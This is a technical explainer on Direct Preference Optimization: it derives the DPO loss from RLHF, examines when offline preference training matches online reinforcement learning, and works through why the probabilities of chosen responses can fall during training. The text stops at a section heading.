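# Why DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses, and when offline preference training matches online reinforcement learning

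## From human comparisons to the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the judgments, then trains the language model on its own samples to score well with that reward model. DPO needs only a fixed set of judged pairs and a loss function of the kind used for classifiers. In theory both methods produce the same trained model, but in practice the DPO loss can fall while the better response of each pair becomes less likely, and online reinforcement learning sometimes gives better results. Both problems come from particular steps in the derivation of the loss.

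### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

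The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens w₁ to w_T,

π(y | x) = π(w₁ | x) × π(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × π(w_T | x, w₁, …, w_T₋₁).

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions, and much of the literature calls the language model a policy. Multiplying many token probabilities gives a very small number; a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

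Supervised finetuning (SFT) is the simplest use of this quantity. Someone supplies a good response to a prompt, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise that response's log probability, with −log π(y | x) as the loss. Preference training usually starts from the resulting model and keeps a frozen copy of it as the reference model, π_ref. The preference objective then penalizes moving away from π_ref. SFT learns only from good examples, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that expert demonstrations are often harder to collect than judgments between two responses.

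### From judgments to rewards

Learning from comparisons requires some model of how the judgments come about. Most of this literature uses one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), a number for its quality, and the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ is

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters: add 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt and all the predicted judgments stay the same. The derivation of DPO depends on this.

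RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model in its first stage. The SFT model generates pairs of responses, and people choose the better response in each pair, y⁺, and reject the other, y⁻. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number. It is trained by maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the pairs.

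In the second stage the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximizes

E(r(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over the model's own responses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the trained model samples, a direction known as reverse KL. The constant β sets how much the model pays for each unit of distance.

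Without that penalty, the model would drift towards responses that the reward model no longer scores accurately, and its responses would become less varied. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) gives the example that a model that maximizes only a safety reward tends to stop answering questions altogether.

Sampling tokens is a discrete step that ordinary gradient descent cannot differentiate through, so the second stage uses reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes a sampled response more likely if it scores above a baseline predicted by a second network, the critic. It also clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to keep each update small. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. Instead, it samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each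 reward and divides by the standard deviation (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). This saves considerable memory because the critic is typically as large as the language model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). PPO can require four networks in memory (language model, reference model, reward model and critic), and reducing this memory use was much of the motive for DPO.

### Deriving the loss

On paper, the second stage of RLHF has an exact solution, which was known before DPO. If the model can take any probability distribution at all, the best one for a reward r is

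π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that this is the optimum, write the reward in terms of π_r and put it back into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_r.

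Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The exponentials multiply the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing by the total, Z = 2.79, gives new probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. B ends slightly below where it started, although judges tend to prefer it to A, so a chosen response can lose probability even at the exact RLHF optimum. A smaller β makes the result much more extreme. At 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, C would take more than 99.9% of the probability.

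For a real model nobody can compute Z. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. DPO gets around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term cancels:

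r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log(π_r(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π_r(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)).

In the example, the log ratio is 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A. Their difference is 2, which is the true difference in reward. Calculating it from the probabilities does not require Z.

The last step is to substitute this difference into the reward model's loss and to replace the unknown optimum π_r with the model in training, π:

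L(π) = −E log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ).

The implicit reward of a response y to a prompt x is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(margin), so it depends only on the margin. Computing it takes four log probabilities, two from each model, and no sampling.

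Its gradient is

∇L = −β E( σ(−margin) × (∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)) ).

The factor σ(−margin) weights each pair. At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every weight is 0.5. A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a margin of +2 has a weight of 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to raise the log probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones without this weight, some of its summaries of forum posts consisted almost entirely of the word "when".

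They also describe the DPO gradient as raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. That is fair for each term separately, but a step that combines them guarantees only a change in the difference between the two log-probabilities, and both probabilities can fall.

### The equivalence claim and its assumptions

According to Rafailov and colleagues, DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". To support this, they define two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same judgments and have the same RLHF optimum. They prove that if β is positive and the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), so writing the reward as a log ratio doesn't exclude any class.

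The theorem concerns only which rewards DPO can express. Three more conditions must hold for training on a particular dataset to find the right one.

DPO assumes that human judgments follow the Bradley-Terry model, but they often do not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists violations such as cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and disagreements between annotators that no single reward function can represent. The usual reward model in RLHF rests on the same assumption, so a violation is not in itself a reason to prefer RLHF.

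The set of models that training can reach must also contain the optimum. The appendix that derives the closed form assumes a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the policy can be any distribution, but a network with finitely many weights cannot represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that if some setting of the weights has the true reward as its implicit reward, DPO fitted to the true preference probabilities finds the RLHF policy. Otherwise, it finds the nearest reward that the network can express, and which reward is nearest depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of responses.

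The paper's example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot raise the second response's probability without lowering the first's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO increases θ to match the first response's win rate. The second response, the best of the three, then loses probability, and the average reward drops below that of the reference model. More data of the same kind would not help. RLHF with the true reward would decrease θ instead. The analysis holds for large β, where training stays close to the reference model, and experiments would have to show how much the problem affects a network with billions of parameters rather than one.

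Finally, the comparisons must determine the reward of every response, up to the constant that Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined. A comparison gives information only about the two responses in it. A chosen and a rejected response can both lose the same proportion of their probability to responses that nobody compared, without changing the loss on that pair. Xiong and colleagues say informally that DPO converges to the optimum only with an infinite dataset that covers the whole space of prompts and responses.

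Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The equivalence holds without this condition, because Z cancels whichever response the optimum favors, and a perfect Bradley-Terry fit would lead DPO to the same policy as RLHF. That policy can still favor the rejected response. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and β is 1. The optimum multiplies the chosen response's relative probability by e², or about 7.4, so the rejected response is still about 13 times as likely. Neither method therefore guarantees that the chosen response will be the more likely of the two.

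### Offline or online, direct loss or reward model

DPO differs from RLHF in two separable ways that discussions often treat as one. It uses neither a reward model nor online optimization. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, attributes the simplicity of DPO and its relatives to both differences together.

Preference training methods differ in where the responses come from and in what signal they train on. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training draws new ones from the model as it changes. As for the signal, a direct loss such as DPO's acts on the probabilities of the responses in judged pairs, while RLHF optimizes the score from a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi's overview of methods lists every direct loss as offline and both PPO and GRPO as online, which reflects how people first used them, but DPO can also train on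 new pairs drawn from the current model.

The meaning of "offline" also varies. Xiong and colleagues apply the word to the human judgments, so they use the term "offline PPO" when people finish judging before PPO starts, even though PPO samples new responses throughout.

Data are on-policy if they are sampled from the current model, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, such as human writers, other models or earlier versions of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this distinction from the one between offline and online training. In DPO, for example, a dataset generated by the reference model is on-policy at the first update and becomes off-policy as training changes the model. An online run can also use off-policy data if it reuses old samples. Many DPO runs start off-policy because they use public datasets generated by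 another model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first finetuning the reference model on the chosen responses in these cases, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data but doesn't remove it.

Iterative DPO lies between training on a fixed dataset and fully online training. In the version of Xiong and colleagues, each round samples pairs of responses to new prompts, obtains judgments on them, and retrains on all the data collected so far, always using the original SFT model as the reference. Online DPO shortens the round to a single update. The judgments may come from people or from a reward model, so training with a direct loss can still involve a reward model, which labels pairs instead of scoring responses during reinforcement learning.

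| Method | Responses | Source of judgments | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed set | Labels fixed in advance | Direct loss on pairs |
| Iterative DPO | New batch from the latest model each round | People or a reward model, once per round | Direct loss on pairs |
| Online DPO | New pairs from the current model at each update | Usually an automatic judge or reward model | Direct loss on pairs |
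| RLHF with PPO or GRPO | New samples throughout training | Reward model fitted to earlier comparisons | Reward score with KL penalty |

Offline DPO and RLHF, in the first and last rows, differ in every column. If one beats the other in an experiment, we cannot tell from that result alone whether the loss or the use of new responses made the difference. Online DPO helps separate the two because it uses the same loss as offline DPO but trains on new responses, as RLHF does.

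## Why the loss can fall while both responses become less likely

In the DPO loss, the trained model's two probabilities appear only as a ratio. Write R for π(y⁺ | x)/π(y⁻ | x), which is how many times likelier the chosen response is than the rejected one, and R_ref for the same ratio under the reference model. The margin is then β log(R/R_ref), and the loss on the pair becomes

−log σ(β log(R/R_ref)) = log(1 + (R_ref/R)^β).

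R_ref stays constant during training, so the loss on the pair can fall only if R grows. R doubles if the chosen response becomes twice as likely and the rejected one's probability stays the same. It also doubles if the chosen response drops to half its probability and the rejected one to a quarter. The loss falls by the same amount in both cases.

### One loss value, many models

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.30, the rejected response 0.20 and everything else 0.50. Two models that training might produce are:

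| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | R | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.693 |
| Chosen response gains | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 15 | 0.095 |
| Chosen response loses | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 15 | 0.095 |

In both trained models, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's is ten times what it is in the reference model. Their losses are therefore equal, even though one model halves the probability of the preferred response. The loss is the same for any preferred-response probability up to about 0.94, as long as the rejected response has one fifteenth of that probability. Changing β changes both losses equally, and at β = 0.1 both are 0.585.

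Log probabilities change more for long responses. Suppose the log probability of the chosen response falls by 20 and that of the rejected response by 40. At β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127, which looks like successful training even though the chosen response is now almost 500 million times less likely than before.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log probability of the chosen responses in the dataset. The definition also applies to single pairs. If a pair's margin has grown and its chosen response has become less likely, the rejected response must have lost a larger share of its probability. Several other preference losses depend on the same difference between two log probabilities,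 so they can also fall while both responses become less likely.

A prompt with N possible responses has N − 1 free probabilities, because the probabilities must sum to one. Fitting a comparison between two responses fixes the ratio of their probabilities. A set of comparisons that links k responses, directly or through intermediate ones, fixes all the ratios among those k, but not their combined probability. If the comparisons link all N responses, the combined probability must be one, so every probability is determined.

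In the example, treat everything else as a single response C. Suppose judges prefer the chosen response to the rejected one in 10 of 11 comparisons, the rate that a tenfold increase in the ratio predicts at β = 1. Comparisons with C would now settle the matter:

- If judges find C exactly as good as the rejected response, the three probabilities stand in the proportion 15 : 1 : 2.5, and the chosen response rises to 0.81.
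- If they find C as good as the chosen response, the proportion is 15 : 1 : 25, and the chosen response ends at 0.37.
- If they prefer C to the chosen response in 10 of 11 comparisons, the proportion is 15 : 1 : 250, and the chosen response falls to 0.06.

The original pair is equally consistent with all three. Real datasets rarely contain the missing comparisons, because they typically hold only two of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt.

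An ordinary reward model has a related problem. Although adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt is harmless, as the derivation of DPO showed, adding it to only the two compared responses changes the optimal policy while leaving the loss on that pair unchanged. RLHF at least applies its KL penalty to whatever the model samples in training, including responses outside the dataset. The offline DPO loss has no term for those responses.

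Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, make the point in another way: they derive the DPO loss from a different and much worse objective. The KL penalty is a sum of terms π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over all responses. Keep only the terms for responses in the dataset and drop the rest. At the optimum of this truncated objective, every compared response y satisfies

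r(y) − β (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) = λ,

where λ is the same for all responses to the prompt. Subtracting the equation for the rejected response from the one for the chosen response removes λ, and what remains is the reward difference from which the DPO loss follows.

The optimum is very different from that of RLHF. The penalty does not apply to responses outside the dataset, so λ is at least as large as the highest reward among them. Solving for the probability gives π(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λ)/β − 1). If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as y's, the exponent is −1 or lower, and the probability of y falls to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value. The chosen response in the example would drop from 0.30 to about 0.11 or less. With only two compared responses per prompt, a better one almost certainly exists outside the dataset. Nobody deliberately trains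 with the truncated objective, and the result does not predict a fall of this size in practice. But it shows that the DPO loss alone cannot enforce the penalty outside the dataset, although the usual derivation starts from an objective that includes it.

### Pairs whose labels all agree

The loss has a second weakness, which concerns how far the ratio should grow. Suppose judges label the same pair several times and prefer y⁺ in a fraction p of the labels. The average loss at margin m is

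−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

and it is lowest at m = log(p/(1 − p)). This best margin is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.4 for p = 0.8 and about 4.6 for p = 0.99. At p = 1 the second term disappears. The remaining term, −log σ(m), keeps shrinking as m grows and never reaches zero, so no finite margin is best. A pair with a single label always has p = 1.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one response always beats another, the closed-form RLHF optimum gives the losing response a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty. This happens because, under Bradley-Terry, the winning response must have an infinitely higher reward. To reach a margin of m, the ratio R has to grow by a factor of e^(m/β). For p = 0.8, that factor is 4 at β = 1 and about a million at β = 0.1. So β does control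 how far the model moves for a finite margin, but for an infinite margin the factor is infinite at every β.

This can happen even when people disagree about which response is better. If 80% of people would prefer one response, three independent labels will all favor it about half the time, and with only one label, the disagreement can't appear in the data.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three responses, each with its own adjustable score, and three comparisons: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. They trained for 18,000 steps at several penalty strengths. Each time, DPO moved nearly all the probability to A, although a strong penalty should have kept the model near the uniform reference. B lost probability even though it was the chosen response in one comparison. A gained because the comparisons included every possible response, so the probability that B and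 C lost could only move to A.

The same argument seems to apply to the reward model in RLHF, which trains on the same labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because its reward model never fits the labels perfectly. Practitioners regularize the reward model, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

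The DPO loss doesn't fix the common level of the two responses' probabilities, and it keeps falling as the margin between them grows. Together, these properties allow much worse outcomes than either does alone. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the loss approaches its minimum exactly when the rejected responses' total probability goes to zero while each chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Nearly all the remaining probability can go to responses that never appeared in training.

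In the running example with β = 1, a model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.9 and the rejected response one in a million has a loss of about 0.0000017. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.001 and one in a billion has a lower loss, about 0.0000015, even though it almost never produces the chosen response.

Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is closer to practice than it looks, because most pairs have only one or a few labels and the model has far more parameters than the dataset has pairs. A larger β slows the approach to a solution with an infinite margin but does not remove that solution. A real run never reaches it, because the weight σ(−margin) on a pair's gradient falls to 0.007 when the margin reaches 5, and most runs stop after a few passes through the data. The theorem therefore describes the direction in which the loss keeps falling, and how far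 the model moves that way depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

### A finite target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), to deal with the unbounded margin. They start with a general objective to maximize, the average of Ψ(q) minus a KL penalty of strength τ. Here q is the probability that the model's response is preferred to one drawn from the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function.

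If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and Bradley-Terry holds, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. This Ψ has no upper limit, and it puts great weight on making near-certain wins even more certain. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 increases Ψ by 0.41, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 increases Ψ by 2.31. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead, which reduces those increases to 0.1 and 0.009. A large enough penalty can then outweigh any preference, however one-sided.

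To train on labeled pairs, let h be the margin without the factor β:

h = log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)).

Each pair enters the loss twice, once in each order. In one order the label is 1 and the term is (h − 1/τ)². In the other the label is 0 and the term is h². Their sum is lowest halfway between the two targets, so up to constants the IPO loss on a pair is

(h − 1/(2τ))².

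When h passes 1/(2τ), the IPO loss rises again and its gradient reverses. With two responses, a uniform reference and a judge who always prefers the first, DPO drives the first response's probability towards 1 at every β. IPO raises it only to σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.99 for τ = 0.1, 0.62 for τ = 1 and close to the reference's 0.5 for very large τ.

IPO also leaves the common level of the two probabilities free, because h depends only on their ratio. At τ = 0.217, the target for h is 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, so both trained models in the table have an IPO loss of almost zero, including the one that halves the chosen response's probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a unique optimum if the data can contain every response that the reference model can produce. Their counterexample without this condition has three responses, only two of which appear in the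 data. Infinitely many models then minimize the loss, all with the same probability ratio between those two responses but with any amount of probability on the third.

### Why the average implicit reward falls

Neither weakness explains why the chosen response should lose probability more often than it gains. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, offered a reason based on an identity. Average the implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference model, and the result is

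E_ref(β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))) = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's samples. It is zero at the start of training and positive once the two models differ, so the average implicit reward must fall.

The identity constrains the average implicit reward over all of the reference model's responses, but it doesn't determine the implicit reward of the chosen ones. In the running example at β = 1, with everything else treated as one response, the average is negative in both models. It is −0.24 in the model where the chosen response becomes more likely and −0.55 in the one where it becomes less likely. The chosen response's own implicit reward is 0.41 in the first model and −0.69 in the second.

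To close this gap, Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model was trained by SFT on only the chosen responses and reproduces their distribution exactly. The chosen responses can then be treated as samples from the reference model, so their average implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive and is negative once the model differs from the reference.

The 2024 paper also reports an experiment that trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts. After SFT, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed above zero.

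Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that the assumption does not match the usual way of collecting data. More often, both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, such as the reference model, and a judge picks the better one, so the chosen responses are better than typical samples.

If both responses are independent samples from the reference model, the identity still implies that the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses add up to −2β KL(π_ref ‖ π). The two averages differ by the average margin M, so the chosen average is M/2 − β KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is positive whenever M is greater than 2β KL(π_ref ‖ π), so a model that widens the margin without moving far from the reference can make chosen responses more likely.

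Even under the original assumption, the result is about an average over new samples. A large network could raise the probability of every chosen response in a finite training set and lower the probability only of responses outside it. The argument makes a fall unsurprising after SFT on chosen responses, but it doesn't prove that one must occur on the training pairs.

### The first reports

By April 2024, less than a year after the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues had described falling probabilities of chosen responses as well observed, citing work by Pal and colleagues from the same year. Groups led by Yuan, Tajwar, Pang and Liu also reported in 2024 that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses tended to fall together.

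The early papers disagreed about the cause. According to Razin and colleagues, Tajwar's group pointed to the model's limited capacity, while both Tajwar's and Pal's groups considered interactions between training examples or between tokens in a response. Rafailov's group attributed the drop to the SFT stage.

Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by removing most of the complications. Each training run used a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one chosen and one rejected answer, each a single token. They trained three models, with about 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on the chosen tokens and then with DPO. Averaged over ten prompts, the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training ranged from 0.21 to 0.96, depending on the model and the pair of tokens. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability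 of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03.

They found similar drops without the SFT stage, and with IPO in place of DPO. The Pythia experiment suggests that SFT on the chosen responses may make the effect stronger, but the effect does not require SFT, long responses or competing examples. The IPO result is consistent with the algebra, since a finite target for the gap does not prevent both probabilities from falling.

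Later work found that both probabilities also fell on data outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a test set, Llama 3-8B gave both the chosen and the rejected responses lower average log probabilities after DPO than it had after SFT.

### What the loss permits and what training does

Many models have a low loss, but gradient descent starts at the reference model and reaches only one of them. Suppose each response in the running example had its own independent score, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. The DPO gradient would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected response's score by the same amount and leave all other scores unchanged. Once the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's had grown tenfold, the probabilities would be 0.63 for the chosen response, 0.04 for the rejected one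 and 0.33 for everything else. The loss would be just as low, at 0.15, but the chosen response's probability would have more than doubled.

The loss therefore allows both responses to become less likely, but does not by itself cause this. A language model uses the same weights to score every response, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely also changes the probabilities of the chosen response and of responses that were not compared. Even the logits for the single-token answers "Yes" and "No" come from the same internal vector, and a gradient step changes that vector for both.

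## Why similar responses make the chosen one lose probability

According to Razin and colleagues, the groups led by Tajwar and Pal both suggested informally in 2024 that chosen responses lose the most probability when they resemble the rejected ones. Pal and colleagues measured resemblance by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. In controlled settings, they showed that training on pairs with a small edit distance can make chosen responses less likely, and they proposed a modified loss, DPOP, that penalizes this drop.

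### Pairs that share most of their text

Suppose each word is a token, the chosen response is "The total is 12 dollars", and the rejected one is "The total is 15 dollars". The first three words follow the same context in both responses, so their log probabilities cancel in the margin. At the fourth word, DPO raises the probability of "12" relative to "15".

The chosen response can lose probability at its last word, "dollars". DPO raises the probability of "dollars" after "12" and lowers it after "15". The network represents these two contexts almost identically, so the two updates nearly cancel, and the downward one can be stronger. In that case "dollars" also becomes less likely after "12", even though it is a correct word there.

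If two long responses differ only in one early token, every later token is in this position, and the small losses compound. If each of 300 tokens loses 1% of its probability, the response keeps only about 5% of its original probability.

### When the gradients overlap

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the same interaction for margin-based losses in general and calls it gradient entanglement. We write g⁺ for the gradient of log π(y⁺ | x) with respect to the network's weights, and g⁻ for the gradient of log π(y⁻ | x). Their inner product, g⁺·g⁻, multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions.

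A small DPO step on one pair moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻. The two log probabilities then change in proportion to

chosen: ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖².

The chosen response therefore loses probability when g⁺·g⁻ is greater than ‖g⁺‖². For example, if g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), the inner product is 2, so the chosen log probability falls by 1 and the rejected one by 3. The margin still grows, because the difference between the two changes is ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. If g⁺·g⁻ is instead greater than ‖g⁻‖², both responses become more likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* warns that this could make unsafe rejected responses more common.

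Even when the two gradients point in similar directions, the chosen response's probability can fall only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, because the inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. This is likely when the model already predicts the chosen response with confidence, which makes its gradient short. SFT on the chosen responses produces this confidence, which fits the Pythia experiment, where the implicit rewards of chosen responses fell after SFT but stayed above zero without it. A rejected response with more tokens also tends to have a longer gradient, because the gradient sums over tokens.

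### Hidden vectors and output vectors

The gradient condition applies to any network, but it can't be used to tell which responses gain the lost probability. To find out, Razin and colleagues analyze the last layer. For each context, the network computes a hidden embedding h, a list of numbers that summarizes the prompt and the tokens so far. Each token z in the vocabulary has an output vector W_z, which is the same in every context, and the token's logit is the inner product W_z·h.

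In a real network, h depends on the weights of the earlier layers. The analysis instead treats each h as free parameters that training can change directly, along with the output vectors. This simplification, called the unconstrained features model, is common in deep learning theory. The analysis also takes the limit of very small gradient steps.

Training on a single pair of one-token responses with output vectors W₊ and W₋ moves the hidden state h in the direction W₊ − W₋, which increases the gap between their logits fastest. This also changes the logit of every other token z, at the rate W_z·(W₊ − W₋). Of these other tokens, the ones with the largest dot product therefore gain the most log probability.

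The chosen token gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. Apart from a positive factor that depends on the loss, its log probability changes at the rate

m − (1 − p₊ + p₋) W₊·W₋ − Σ p_z W_z·(W₊ − W₋),

where p₊, p₋ and p_z are the current probabilities and the sum runs over all tokens outside the pair. The term m is never negative:

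m = (1 − p₊)‖W₊‖² + p₋‖W₋‖² + (1 − p₊ + p₋)‖h‖².

The more closely the two output vectors align, the more the W₊·W₋ term lowers the chosen token's probability. The sum adds competition from other tokens whose logits rise as h moves, and more likely tokens have a larger effect.

The part of m that contains ‖h‖² comes from training the output vectors, and it always favors the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if h stays fixed and only the output vectors change, the chosen token can never lose probability in this one-pair setting. Training a softmax model to make an unlikely output less likely tends to move probability to the output that is already most likely, which researchers call the squeezing effect. By Razin and colleagues' proof, this effect can't make the chosen token lose probability here unless the hidden vector also changes.

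### An example with No, Never and Yes

Suppose a model can answer only "No", "Never" or "Yes", hidden vectors have two entries, and the output vectors stay fixed. The chosen answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Never". Training then moves h along (2, 0) − (3, −1) = (−1, 1). Half a step in that direction has these effects:

| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
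|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 0) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +1.5 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The step makes "No" 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, which lowers the DPO loss at β = 1 from 0.69 to 0.31. But "No" itself becomes less likely, and all the probability that "No" and "Never" lose goes to "Yes", the only other answer. This happens because the vectors for "No" and "Never" both have large positive first entries, and the entry for "Never" is larger. Subtracting the "Never" vector from the "No" vector therefore gives a direction that points away from both and towards "Yes".

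The fall also speeds up. At the start, "No" holds most of the probability, so its logit nearly determines the average logit, and its log probability falls at a rate of only 0.05 per full step. As "Yes" gains probability, the average logit rises, and by the end of the half step the rate is about 2 per full step. Another half step would leave "No" at 0.10 and "Yes" at 0.90.

Suppose instead that the rejected answer is "Yes". The direction becomes (4, −1), and a tenth of a step changes the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" to 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01. "No" still loses a little probability, but it goes to "Never", which has the same meaning.

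The result in this example depends on holding the output vectors fixed. The starting probabilities require a hidden vector of about (1.66, 3.80), whose squared length is about 17. If the output vectors could train at the same rate, the ‖h‖² part of m would add about 4.3 to the rate for "No", and "No" would gain probability at first. In a real model, the outcome depends on which of the two effects is larger.

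Razin and colleagues also measured the output vectors of real models. For two pairs of tokens in each of three models, they split W₊ − W₋ into a part parallel to W₊ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six cases. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16, so the difference was almost perpendicular to the output vector for "No". Output vectors tend to encode meaning, so such a direction could plausibly favor unrelated or opposite answers.

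### Where the probability went in real models

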